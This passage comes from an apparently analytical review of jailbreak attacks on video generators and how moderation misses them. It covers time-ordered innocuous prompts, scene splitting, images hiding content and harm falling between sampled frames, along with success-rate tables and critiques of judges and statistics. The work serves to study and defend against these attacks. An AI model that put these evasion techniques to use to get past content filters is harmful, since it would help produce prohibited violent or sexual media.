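| Pornography | 21.5% | 8.5% | 16.5% | 34.0% |
| Borderline pornography | 42.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.5% |
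| Violence | 75.5% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Gore | 66.5% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Disturbing content | 73.0% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| Public figures | 36.5% | 30.5% | 45.5% | 40.5% |
| Discrimination | 48.5% | 50.5% | 48.5% | 56.0% |
| Political sensitivity | 76.5% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Copyright | 44.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Illegal activities | 76.5% | 78.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
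| Misinformation | 62.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Sequential action | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| Dynamic variation | 91.5% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Coherent contextual risk | 86.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 58.6% | 62.6% | 65.5% |

Human judges gave rates within 3.5 points of these in every cell. Lu and colleagues don't report how many judges there were or whether they saw moving clips or stills.

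The rates are multiples of half a percentage point, but one video for each of the 50 requests would give multiples of two points. The team may have generated several videos per request, which would make the rates look more precise than they are with only 50 requests.

TempJail's success rate averaged about 86% for the three temporal subdivisions and 56% for the other 11, with pornography averaging only 20%. TFM's results were nearly the reverse, with the highest rate for pornography and much lower ones for the temporal subdivisions. The two studies used different kinds of generator and different judges, so the contrast in pattern is more informative than the difference between any two numbers.

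### Percentage points or relative gains

According to the abstract, TempJail improves on earlier methods by 23.3% when GPT-5.2 is the judge and 22.0% when humans are, figures that must be percentage points. Lu and colleagues compared TempJail with other methods on only four subdivisions, and the next table averages those results over the four services and both kinds of judge. VII, the strongest earlier method overall, places instructions inside the supplied picture.

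| Subdivision | Benchmark prompt | SceneSplit | VII | TempJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 29.4% | 39.8% | 49.1% | 71.5% |
| Gore | 21.0% | 32.7% | 46.6% | 63.3% |
| Illegal activities | 32.7% | 33.9% | 50.5% | 76.1% |
| Sequential action | 39.3% | 43.4% | 54.9% | 83.9% |
| Average | 30.6% | 37.4% | 50.3% | 73.7% |

TempJail's average is about 23 points higher than VII's, a relative gain of about 47%. Its lead over the best earlier method for each service and subdivision is about 22 points, a relative gain of 44%. Lu and colleagues don't report the earlier methods' scores separately for each kind of judge, so readers can't recalculate the exact figures of 23.3 and 22.0.

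The averages for all 14 subdivisions can't confirm the lead, because only the four in the table were compared with earlier methods. Those four also leave out two of the three temporal subdivisions, where TempJail's rates were highest.

TempJail gained 45 points over the benchmark prompts for sequential action, compared with 42 to 43 for the other three subdivisions. Its high rate for sequential action is therefore due in good part to the benchmark prompts' higher rate there. Its gain over VII does stand out somewhat for sequential action, at 29 points compared with 17 to 26 for the others.

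The earlier methods may also have been at a disadvantage. SceneSplit succeeded on at least 90% of violence requests in its own study, which allowed up to 15 attempts per request, but on only 40% in Lu and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues don't explain which picture the text-only methods received or how many attempts each method was allowed.

### What each part of TempJail contributes

Lu and colleagues also tested weaker versions. These averages cover the four services and both kinds of judge.

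| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original description as the instruction | 4.8% |
| Instruction with neither time order nor the fixed pattern | 17.0% |
| First image without the alteration | 32.7% |
| Time-ordered instruction without the fixed pattern | 39.2% |
| Simpler alteration of the image | 47.2% |
| Full TempJail | 62.5% |

Time order seems to matter, since adding it to the bare instruction raised the success rate by 21 to 23 points on every service. However, as in the SceneSplit tests, added detail could explain part of the gain, because Lu and colleagues didn't test an equally detailed instruction with the stages in the wrong order. The fixed sentence pattern added another 23 points, although it doesn't make the harm more dependent on time.

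Disguise matters at least as much. When the researchers left the image unaltered, the rate fell by about 30 points. The attack almost stopped working when they submitted the original description instead of the reworded instruction.

The result for the original description is hard to reconcile with the comparison table. The benchmark's own prompts averaged 30.6% over four subdivisions, so they would average at least 8.7% over all 14 even if they scored zero on the other ten. The weakened version reached only 4.8%. Either the altered image made refusals more likely when paired with openly harmful text, or the two experiments differed in some way that Lu and colleagues don't mention.

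### Changing the picture and the text together

*RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) had already described an attack on image-to-video generators through both the image and the text prompt, though the attack did not rely on how the video unfolds over time. The system edits an ordinary photograph and writes an instruction to match, learning from earlier successes which combinations work. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

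The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday images. Any unsafe video counted as a success, even if it didn't match a particular prohibited request. On two generators, changing only the text succeeded 51.2% of the time and changing only the picture 47.8%. Changing both independently reached 79.7%, and coordinating the changes raised that to 87.2%, so most of the improvement came from using both inputs.

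The abstract describes the targets as commercial, but all four generators in the study are open-source. When Lu and colleagues ran RunawayEvil on commercial services, it averaged about 40% across the four subdivisions in their comparison.

RunawayEvil's example videos also develop over time, from a calm scene to an explosion or a monster, but either one is visible in a single frame. An attack can therefore produce a video that turns harmful as it plays, even though the harm doesn't depend on the sequence of frames. TempJail's results need to be checked for the same issue.

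### A test generator rewarded for time-ordered prompts

TEAR, which He and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at CVPR in 2026, uses text alone. They designed it for developers who want to find weaknesses in their own text-to-video models before release.

Its main component is a test generator, a language model that writes prompts for the video model. He and colleagues first trained it on pairs of prompts, each with an openly unsafe request and a milder version that spreads the event over time. They kept only pairs in which the milder version passed automated checks but still produced an unsafe video.

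Training then rewarded the test generator for the prompts it wrote and the videos they produced. A prompt scored higher if a hate-speech classifier rated it harmless and if it resembled the time-ordered examples. A video scored higher if it matched the meaning of the original unsafe request and if its frames fitted together. After this training, another model revised prompts that failed.

None of these rewards measures whether the harm depends on the order of the frames. If the original request is for a vase being smashed, a clip that plainly shows flying shards could earn the full reward, as long as it matches the request, moves coherently and comes from a mild, time-ordered prompt. TEAR therefore searches for prompts that describe events in stages, and the resulting harm may or may not depend on the sequence.

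He and colleagues tested 390 requests, 65 in each of six categories: violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. They didn't include any of T2VSafetyBench's three temporal subdivisions. GPT-4o judged the videos.

| Method | HunyuanVideo | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | 40.8% | 37.2% |
| FLIRT, the strongest earlier method | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| TEAR | 82.3% | 80.5% |

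TEAR's success rate for pornography was 45% on HunyuanVideo and 42% on Wan 2.2, both open-source models, but it exceeded 80% in every other category. He and colleagues ran the prompts through three text filters separately. At least 94% of TEAR's prompts passed each filter, compared with roughly half of FLIRT's. TEAR's lead over FLIRT might therefore be larger than the table shows if a real system checked prompts first.

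Success rates were generally at least 85% for most categories on three commercial services, Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray 2. Prompts developed on one of the five models also worked on a different model 76% of the time on average, which suggests that TEAR finds a weakness the models share.

Eight rounds of revision raised the success rate on the five models from 57–71% to 83–95%. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TEAR trained without the time-ordered examples, so it can't show how much those examples contribute.

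The examples that He and colleagues published show physical attacks on a person. They demonstrate that a mild, staged description can produce harm that a single frame can show.

### Motion or hidden content

Where a violation comes from is easy to confuse with whether one frame can show it. The violation can come from something hidden in the first image or from the movement that the instruction requests. In either case, the finished harm may or may not be visible in a single frame, as the vase example shows.

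| | A still shows the break | Only the ordered clip shows it |
|---|---|---|
| **The first image hides something** | A hidden hammer comes into view and smashes the vase | A hidden crack appears and the halves slowly part |
| **The first image is ordinary** | A cat pushes the vase off a table and it smashes | Two hands pull a cracked vase apart |

TempJail's design puts it in the top row, but its results don't show how much the hidden content contributes. If that content simply appeared during generation, the instruction without time order should have done better than 17%. The description of change evidently helps, perhaps by moving the scene towards the violation or by affecting how the generator interprets the hidden content.

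The attack was not tested using the same instruction with an ordinary, unaltered picture. If the success rate stayed near 62% in that test, the instruction would explain most of the success and the hidden content would be unnecessary, whereas a sharp drop would mean the attack depends on the hidden content. None of the weaker versions tests this, because the one without the alteration uses a picture that shows the prohibited content openly.

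Lu and colleagues argue that unsafe meaning can emerge from how frames combine over time, which would put TempJail in the right-hand column. But their formal goal is a video that passes the service's checks and shows the prohibited concept as it unfolds. This goal doesn't require J(x_i) = 0 for every frame, so a clip that ends on an openly prohibited image would also satisfy it.

TempJail's high success rates for violence, gore and disturbing content suggest that many of its successful attacks produce content that is harmful even in a single frame. It is less clear whether this is true of the temporal subdivisions, since dynamic variation includes transformations that end on a disturbing image.

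TEAR uses no starting image, so the only remaining question is whether the harm appears in individual frames or only in their sequence. To answer this for both attacks, a judge could rate every still from each successful video separately, without seeing the prompt or the other frames. If all the stills from a video were rated harmless, that would be evidence that the harm lies in the sequence. Neither team reports this test, although it would require no new videos.

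## Why checks on prompts and single frames miss it

A service that checks both prompts and finished videos has two chances to stop a prohibited clip. The prompt check can miss the request because the wording names nothing prohibited, or because the check scores parts of the request separately and never combines the scores. The frame check can miss the video because the harmful moment falls between sampled frames, or because no single frame shows the harm.

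| What goes wrong | With the vase | Attacks that depend on it | Would sampling more frames fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent wording | The prompt mentions a cat, a vase and shards, but no breaking | SceneSplit, TFM, BSB, TEAR and TempJail | No |
| Separate scoring | The check passes the cat scene, then passes the shards scene | Shots requested one at a time; TempJail, if the service checks picture and text separately | No |
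| Sampling gap | The vase smashes between two sampled stills | None by design, but TFM and BSB may benefit when the omitted event is brief | Yes |
| No frame shows the harm | The vase slowly splits, and every still looks acceptable | Attacks that produce sequence-only or implied harm, which may include some TempJail videos | No |

If innocent wording gets a request past the prompt check but the video shows flying shards for two seconds, an ordinary frame check can still catch it. A check can also examine a harmful frame and mistakenly pass it.

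### Innocent wording

The simplest prompt check looks for words on a list. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, a proposed set of defences for text-to-video generators, write the rule as

block x if k ⊆ x for some k in K

where x is the prompt, K is the list, and k ⊆ x means that k appears somewhere in the text. Taken literally, a list containing "break" would block a film about breakfast and accept one that goes from a cat beside a vase to the same cat among shards.

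Liang and colleagues also describe a check for implied meaning. It runs the prompt through Toxic-BERT, a language model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and blocks the prompt if the estimate reaches 0.5. This goes beyond matching words, but a calm description of a cat and some shards would presumably score low even if the finished video showed prohibited content.

Chen and colleagues assume a check of the word-matching kind when they explain why TFM works. They give each prompt a risk score,

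R(X) = Σ m(w) × r(w), summed over the words w in the prompt X

where m(w) is 1 if the word is sensitive and 0 otherwise, and r(w) measures how explicit it is. They then assume that the chance of a refusal rises with R. It follows that replacing explicit words with milder ones always helps the attacker, but this is a consequence of the assumption and not a finding about any service. The sum also ignores how the words relate to each other. "The cat breaks the vase" and "the vase breaks the cat" get the same score.

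A prompt that describes a whole vase and then shards, without mentioning the break, gets past a check for certain words but not one that infers what happened in between.

### Scenes scored one at a time

Suppose h is a check's harmfulness score and τ is the score at which it blocks. Separate scoring fails when

h(s_i) < τ for every scene s_i, but h(s_1, …, s_n) ≥ τ.

Lee and colleagues measured something close to this by running SceneSplit's prompts through OpenAI's Moderation API, which rates text for harmfulness from 0 to 1. They scored the scenes both together and one by one. The prompts came from the last attempt at each request on Veo 2, in the five categories the API covers. The last column gives the attack's success rate on Veo 2.

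| Category | Original request | All scenes together | Average over single scenes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Borderline pornography | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Violence | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 80% |
| Discrimination | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 65% |

In four of the five categories, the scenes' joint score was at least twice their average individual score. For violence, the joint score was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.04 for individual scenes. Checking the scenes together therefore reveals some of the prohibited content that splitting hides, though the joint score was still lower than the original request's score in every category.

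The effect on blocking depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the check would block a typical pornography prompt if it read all the scenes together, but not if it read them separately. A typical violence request would pass even in its original form, because it scores only 0.35.

A whole-prompt score above the average for its scenes doesn't establish that the tool noticed how the scenes fit together. A check that reads scenes separately would normally block the prompt if any one scene failed, so the whole-prompt score should be compared with the highest scene score. Four scenes that score 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 average 0.25. If the whole prompt then scored 0.52, the tool might only have reacted to the explicit scene, with the three mild ones lowering the score. The scores would show that reading the scenes together adds something only if the whole prompt scored higher than its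 highest-scoring scene, which can't be determined from averages.

For discrimination, reading the scenes together made no difference. The tool gave a score of 0.03 either way, yet the attack succeeded on 65% of these requests. In the example Lee and colleagues published, the insult comes from a gesture rather than any of the words. Reading scenes together fixes the problem of scoring them separately, but it can't help if the check fails to detect what they mean.

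In the other four categories, the attack tended to succeed more often where the joint score was lower. This would fit if Veo 2's prompt check evaluated the whole prompt, but the evidence is weak because it covers only four categories and the scores come from another company's moderation tool.

It isn't clear that any commercial service scores scenes separately. In BSB's automated search, Peng and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard in place of the service's prompt check. Llama Guard scored the descriptions of the beginning and the end separately, and the search rejected a pair if either failed. But the attack then joins the two descriptions into a single prompt. When a commercial service accepts that prompt, its check may have processed the whole text and found no violation because the wording is innocent.

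Scoring each part separately is a more plausible explanation when the parts arrive separately, as when a user requests shots one at a time. It could also apply to an image-to-video service that sends the picture to one classifier and the instruction to another.

### Events between the sampled frames

Suppose a frame check takes a still every s seconds, and a harmful event stays on screen for d seconds. If the event starts at a random moment relative to the samples, the chance that at least one still catches it is

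P(seen) = min(1, d / s).

Suppose a check samples one frame every s seconds, and an event lasts d seconds and is equally likely to start at any time. The chance that a sampled frame shows the event is d/s, up to a maximum of 100%. If the vase takes 0.4 seconds to smash, the chance is 40% at one frame per second, 80% at two, and 100% at 2.5 or more.

A classifier may fail to recognise an event even when a sampled frame shows it. If it recognises 90% of the smashing vases it is shown, the chance of catching one when sampling two frames per second falls from 80% to 72%.

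Some systems check a fixed number of stills however long the video is. Sixteen evenly spaced stills, including the first and last frames, are a third of a second apart in a five-second clip and one second apart in a 15-second clip. A 0.4-second event, such as a vase smashing, would always appear in at least one still from the shorter clip, but would have only a 40% chance of appearing in one from the longer clip. As generators produce longer clips, this kind of check gets weaker unless the provider increases the number of stills.

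The sampling gap matters most for brief events. It probably doesn't explain TFM's 96% success rate for pornography on Hailuo, where GPT-4o judged each video from stills taken every half second. If Hailuo's own check had sampled one still per second, starting from the first frame, and been as strict as GPT-4o, it would have examined every other still that GPT-4o saw. On average, it should then have caught at least half of the videos that GPT-4o rated unsafe, but it blocked at most 4% of the requests. Either Hailuo samples far less often than once a second or, more likely, it passes images that GPT-4o rejects. Sexual content usually stays on screen for more than an instant, so sampling more frames wouldn't have helped much.

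However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the same half-second sampling may miss brief unsafe content between the stills. If a vase smashed in a fifth of a second, there would be a 60% chance that none of the stills given to their judge showed it.

### The price of checking every frame

A provider could close the sampling gap by checking every frame. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 of them, so this takes 24 times as much computing as one frame per second. It also gives the classifier many more opportunities to raise a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly rejects a harmless frame with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a harmless clip of n frames is

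1 − (1 − f)^n.

With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, the result is:

| Frames checked in a ten-second clip | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|
| 10 (one per second) | 1.0% |
| 20 (two per second) | 2.0% |
| 240 (every frame) | 21.3% |

Blocking a fifth of all harmless videos would make the service close to unusable. To block only 1% of harmless 240-frame videos, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one frame in 24,000. The provider could reduce false flags by raising the threshold for a block, but the classifier would then miss more real violations.

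The independence assumption probably overstates the problem. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a classifier that mistakes a red scarf for blood in one frame will probably do so in the next 50, but all those errors affect only one clip. Checking every frame would block 0.1% of harmless clips if errors always affected every frame of a clip together, and 24% if no clip ever had more than one error. The true rate is between the two, and a provider would have to measure it on its own videos.

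### When no frame shows the harm

A provider that checked all 240 frames of a clip like the slowly splitting vase would still miss the violation, despite accepting all the false alarms that come with checking every frame.

Researchers who work on defences sometimes leave this case out of their definitions. Liang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

R(v_t) ≥ τ_R for at least one frame v_t

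where R is a risk score for a single frame and τ_R is the level that counts as a violation. Under this definition, the slow split isn't a successful attack at all. Yet in the same paper they warn that harmful content may emerge "across disjoint moments in a video", which makes frame-by-frame detection unreliable. A defence could therefore score perfectly by their definition and miss some of the videos that they warn about.

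Peng and colleagues describe existing checks inconsistently. In one passage, the output check classifies each sampled frame separately. In another, they say BSB works because safety filters assess the prompt or the output "as a whole" and overlook how the content develops. What a provider should fix depends on which description applies, because a check on separate frames lacks the evidence of how the content develops, while a check on the whole clip has that evidence but fails to interpret it.

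### Models that read video

One response is to give the clip to a video-reading model, a language model that receives video frames with a question and replies in text. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether five open models of this kind detect harmful footage that people can plainly see.

The researchers started with 200 ordinary videos and added clips of violence, crime or pornography in three ways. They then asked each of five models directly whether the video contained such material. The table gives the range of the five models' average miss rates.

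| How the harmful clip appeared | Share of videos in which the model answered no |
|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds, at a random point | 93–100% |
| In a corner throughout, at a fifth of the frame's width and height | 71–99% |
| Half transparent, over every frame | 76–100% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the misses in the four-second test partly to sparse sampling. In their example, a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, one every eight seconds, so a four-second clip can fit between two of them.

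Sampling can miss the harmful frames, but by the formula above it would do so only half the time. If sampling were the only problem, a model like the one in the example should have missed about 50% of the clips, rather than over 90%. ShareGPT4Video, which selects key frames instead of spacing them evenly, still missed 98%. The models must often have received a harmful frame and answered no anyway.

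The transparent overlay makes this clearer because the harmful footage was in every frame, so sampling more frames would only have given the models more of what they were already failing to report. The corner clip was also in every frame. Cao and colleagues attribute its omission partly to compression, since these models reduce each frame to a small number of values before the language model receives it. LLaVA-Video, one of these models, missed fewer than 20% of the clips only when they filled at least half the frame's width and height.

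To find out where the information was lost, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video with its image encoder, the component that turns frames into numbers. A classifier using only the encoder's output identified harmful videos considerably more often than the full model did, and both did well on harmless ones. They conclude that the language model gives too little weight to what the encoder supplies. That is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the loss, because a classifier fitted to one narrow task has an advantage over a general model answering a question.

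Models that correctly answered "yes" hadn't always found the inserted footage. When Cao and colleagues asked them for the time and a description, the models often described something harmless from the original video or something that never appeared. One model reported a theft at 59 minutes in a video that was less than two minutes long.

These results don't transfer directly to moderating generated clips. The models were open and fit on two consumer graphics cards, and a provider may use a much stronger model. The example videos last one and a half to three minutes, whereas a generated clip may last five or ten seconds. Sixteen frames cover a short clip quite well, so sampling is less of a problem, but a model might still fail to report what the frames contain.

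### More clips, weaker refusals

*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark for the same kind of model but a different task. It tests whether a video can get a model to answer a harmful question that it should refuse. An attack succeeds if the model's written answer is harmful. The model isn't asked to judge whether the video itself breaks a rule.

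They generated four two-second clips for each of 1,460 harmful questions, with each clip showing a different scene related to the question. They then gave eight models one, two, three or all four clips. In one version the question accompanied the video as text, and in the other it appeared as writing inside the video.

The average success rate over the eight models rose from about 57% with one clip to 65% with four when the question was given as text, and from 67% to 70% when the question was inside the video. The increase varied a lot between models, although Kang and colleagues describe it as consistent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 51% to 69% in the text version, while LLaVA-Video-7B stayed at about 67% throughout.

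The variety of the scenes seems to matter more than the length of the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate was 64% when Kang and colleagues repeated a single clip four times and 80% when they used four different clips. As they added clips, the models' internal representations of harmful videos (the numbers a model computes from its input) moved towards those of harmless ones. A model that moderates video might have a similar weakness and be less likely to flag a varied sequence than a single scene, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

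Models also seem to treat the same content differently depending on whether it arrives as pictures or as a video. When Kang and colleagues supplied the frames as separate images instead of a video, the average attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 77% to 51%. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, Wang, He and colleagues took a picture containing a harmful request and repeated it four times to make a video. Every frame was identical, so frame sampling could not have missed the request, yet two models were less likely to refuse the video than the picture.

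Kang and colleagues used this difference as a defence. They took one random frame from each video and asked the target model whether the image was safe before letting it process the video. This cut the average attack success rate across four models from 67% to 17%, a larger drop than with either of two defences based on added instructions.

This is good evidence for frame checks, but it has limits. The rates varied from 0.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B to 34% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a filter that rejects nearly everything would also produce a low rate. The test was also easier for the defence because the harmful question was written inside the video and the clips illustrated it, so a random frame was likely to contain something objectionable. If the only harmful moment were a vase smashing for 0.4 seconds in a ten-second clip, one random frame would catch it 4% of the time.

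## What the reported success rates measure

In most of the studies, a model judges from stills whether the finished video is unsafe, so a gap that lets a clip past a service's frame check can also distort the attack success rate. The studies also use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts, which makes their rates hard to compare.

### How each study decides that a video is unsafe

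Most of the procedures are based on T2VSafetyBench, in which Miao and colleagues had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 100 against a definition of the relevant risk.

| Study | Judge | What the judge receives | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | GPT-4o, and people separately | One frame per second and the prompt; people watch the whole clip | A score above 50 |
| SceneSplit | GPT-4o | Sampled frames, following the benchmark | A score of 60 or more |
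| TFM | GPT-4o | One frame every half second | Any unsafe frame |
| BSB | GPT-5 | One frame per second and the prompt | Follows the benchmark |
| TempJail | GPT-5.2, and people separately | Not stated | Not stated |

The thresholds of 50 and 60 are equivalent if the judge uses only the scores described in the benchmark's instructions, which are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The lowest score that counts as a success is then 60 under both rules. The instructions assign 60 to frames that partly meet the definition of an unsafe video but "may contain ambiguities", and 40 to mostly safe frames that someone could interpret as unsafe. A cut from a whole vase to shards could reasonably get either score. Some of the successes that Lee and colleagues report for SceneSplit may therefore be videos that GPT-4o scored as ambiguous.

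Chen and colleagues count a TFM attack as successful only if at least one frame of the video is unsafe, so their rule cannot count harm that appears only in the sequence of frames. Yet TFM succeeded on 62.5% of the sequential-action requests, a category the benchmark defines by each frame being harmless on its own. Those successes must be either videos with a visibly harmful frame or mistakes by the judge.

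False alarms add up across frames under this rule, as they do in a service's own frame check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may "over-penalize borderline cases". They don't say whether GPT-4o saw the prompt or the neighbouring stills. If it did, it may have flagged some harmless frames because of their context.

### When the judge sees the prompt

The benchmark's ratings of coherent contextual risk suggested that a judge that sees the prompt may interpret harmless footage as showing what the prompt describes. For example, after reading "a cat breaks a vase", the judge may treat a cut from a whole vase to shards as showing the break. It would then count an attack as successful when the video only implied the harm.

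The effect on a comparison between an attack and a plain request depends on which prompt the judge sees. If it sees the text sent to the service, only the plain request names the violation, which would make the attack look weaker than it is. If it sees the original request in both cases, the hint is the same, but it probably helps the attack more because mild prompts tend to produce more ambiguous footage. Peng and colleagues write only that GPT-5 received "the corresponding prompt", which could mean either.

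Researchers could measure how much the prompt influences the scores by scoring the same videos with and without it. None of the four attack papers reports such a test.

### Agreement with people

Miao and colleagues had at least three volunteers watch each video in full. The volunteers' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at an average of 0.775 across the 14 subdivisions, and the two lowest correlations were in temporal subdivisions.

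An earlier version of the benchmark reported closer agreement between the judge and people. In that version, Miao and colleagues tested four generators and treated temporal risk as a single category, which had the highest correlation of any category, 0.889. But people rated 90.6% of Pika's temporal videos unsafe and less than 5% of those from the other three generators, so a judge could agree with people just by detecting which generators had failed to depict the request. The lower correlations in the later version, which covers nine generators, are probably more reliable.

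Similar overall rates can also hide large disagreements within categories. In the later version, GPT-4o's overall rate for each generator was within about five percentage points of the volunteers' rate. But for copyright on one generator, Vidu, GPT-4o flagged 71.4% of the videos and the volunteers flagged 23.8%. For disturbing content on Vidu, GPT-4o flagged fewer videos than the volunteers did, 22.2% compared with 48.9%.

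Later studies often rely on earlier measurements of agreement with people instead of making their own. Lee and colleagues cite the high correlation with people to support their judge. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generators that take both an image and text, also uses GPT-4o and cites earlier research on that model's agreement with people. Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 but report no human check. The correlation that Miao and colleagues measured on the generators of 2024 may not hold for a different judge, or for videos from prompts deliberately made milder.

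Among the four attack studies, only Lu and colleagues report human ratings of their own videos. The rates from those ratings were close to GPT-5.2's, but similar rates don't show that the two agreed about individual videos. A model and a person could each flag 60 of 100 videos, flag only 20 of the same ones, and disagree about the remaining 80. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts matched.

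### How retries change a rate

Lee and colleagues report how SceneSplit's success rate rises with the number of attempts, up to its limit of 15:

| Attempts allowed per request | Veo 2 | Hailuo | Luma Ray2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 56.4% | Not reported |
| 5 | 60.9% | 72.3% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 83.2% | 72.7% |
| 15 | 78.2% | 84.1% | 77.2% |

The benchmark's own prompts got one attempt each. When SceneSplit is also limited to one attempt, its success rate is about 10 percentage points higher than theirs on Veo 2 and 16 points higher on Hailuo. When SceneSplit gets 15 attempts, its lead is 45 points on Veo 2 and 43 on Hailuo.

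Repeating a plain prompt could also raise its rate, because the generator starts from new noise each time. If request i succeeds with probability p_i on each attempt, the expected rate after k attempts is

the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all requests.

If half the requests succeeded 60% of the time and the other half 5%, the success rate for a single attempt would be 32.5%, close to the plain prompts' 33.1% on Veo 2. Allowing 15 attempts per request, with no change to the wording, would raise the rate to about 77%, close to SceneSplit's. These probabilities are invented, and real plain prompts might do much worse, since a filter that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it every time. But without a test that gives plain prompts 15 attempts, readers can't tell how much of SceneSplit's lead comes from repeated attempts. The image-attack method RPG-RT, which also got 15 attempts, reached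 61.8% on Veo 2.

Retries also increase the chance that a judging error counts as a success. SceneSplit stops retrying once GPT-4o scores a video 60 or higher, and that same score makes the request a success. If GPT-4o wrongly flags 2% of harmless videos, a request has a 26% chance of counting as a success after 15 attempts that produce only harmless videos, and a 54% chance if the error rate is 5%. This calculation assumes independent errors, so it probably overstates the effect when the videos are similar.

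GPT-4o's error rate on SceneSplit's videos is unknown, but it can be high on temporal material. In Miao and colleagues' tests of dynamic variation on Open-Sora-Plan, GPT-4o flagged 45.7% of the videos and people flagged 17.1%, so GPT-4o must have flagged at least a third of the videos that people considered safe. This was the worst case among the temporal subdivisions.

BSB used an average of 2.46 videos per request on Veo 3.1, compared with 5.54 attempts for SceneSplit on Veo 2. Peng and colleagues don't report BSB's average for the other services, or how many videos SceneSplit used when they reran it. BSB's way of counting successes has one advantage, which is that GPT-5 judges the result only after other models have guided the search, so the search can't continue until GPT-5 makes a mistake.

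### How much a small sample can tell

SceneSplit succeeded on 17 of 20 sequential-action requests on Veo 2, or 85%. A 95% Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying rates that fit such a result. For a proportion p from n requests, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If an attack succeeds in 17 of 20 requests (85%), the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 64% to 95%. SceneSplit succeeded in 2 of 20 requests for pornography on Sora 2, which gives an interval of about 3% to 30%.

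Success rates are more precise when they are averaged over many requests. SceneSplit's 68.6% success rate on Sora 2 comes from 220 requests and has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 74%. Peng and colleagues used 700 requests, which narrows the interval to less than four percentage points on either side of a rate near 50% or 60%.

These intervals cover only chance variation in which requests were chosen, and they assume that the results are independent. They don't cover a biased judge, a change to the service, or the reuse of successful strategies from one request to the next. Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the initial split of each request, which they had kept fixed in their main experiments. When they reran SceneSplit on Veo 2 with new initial splits, the average success rate fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%, but the rates for individual subdivisions changed by up to ten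 points, which is two requests out of 20.

### The same attack in different studies

When Peng and colleagues reran SceneSplit to compare it with BSB, SceneSplit's success rate was much lower than in the original study. The table also shows results calculated from Peng and colleagues' figures for the 11 subdivisions that both studies cover.

| Result | Sora 2 | Kling 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SceneSplit, original study (11 subdivisions) | 68.6% | 78.6% |
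| SceneSplit, rerun (14 subdivisions) | 52.3% | 56.0% |
| SceneSplit, rerun (the same 11) | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Plain prompts, original study (11 subdivisions) | 30.5% | 37.2% |
| Plain prompts, rerun (the same 11) | 37.3% | 41.5% |

The choice of subdivisions accounts for more than half of the gap on Sora 2 and about two-fifths of the gap on Kling. The rerun included public figures and copyright, on which SceneSplit does badly, and coherent contextual risk, on which it succeeded 40% of the time. The remaining gap of 7.5 points on Sora 2 is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the remaining 13 points on Kling are beyond it.

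The rerun differed from the original in several other ways. Each team drew its own requests from the benchmark, 20 per subdivision in the original and 50 in the rerun. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the judge. The services may also have changed their filters between September 2025, when Lee and colleagues first released their paper, and July 2026, when Peng and colleagues released theirs. Peng and colleagues say they followed the original procedure as closely as possible, but they don't confirm that SceneSplit got all 15 attempts.

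A stricter judge or better filters would normally lower the rates for plain prompts too. In the rerun, those rates were four to seven points higher than in the original, while SceneSplit's were lower. The cause may therefore be something that affects SceneSplit more than plain prompts, such as fewer attempts or a less effective reimplementation. The change of judge could also have this effect if GPT-4o still decided when to stop and GPT-5 then scored the video, because some of GPT-4o's mistakes would no longer count as successes. The published details aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

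SceneSplit's success rate for violence on Kling was 100% in the original study, 72% in Peng and colleagues' tests and about 39% when Lu and colleagues reran it for the TempJail study. Plain prompts also did worse in Lu and colleagues' tests, succeeding 25% of the time compared with 60% and 62% in the other two studies. Lu and colleagues tested image-to-video services, so the overall set-up probably affected the results more than anything particular to SceneSplit.

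### Results for replaced models

Many of these rates come from tests of models that have since been withdrawn or replaced. OpenAI has withdrawn Sora 2. Lee and colleagues tested Veo 2, Kling 1 and an early Hailuo model, T2V-01-Director, all of which have successors.

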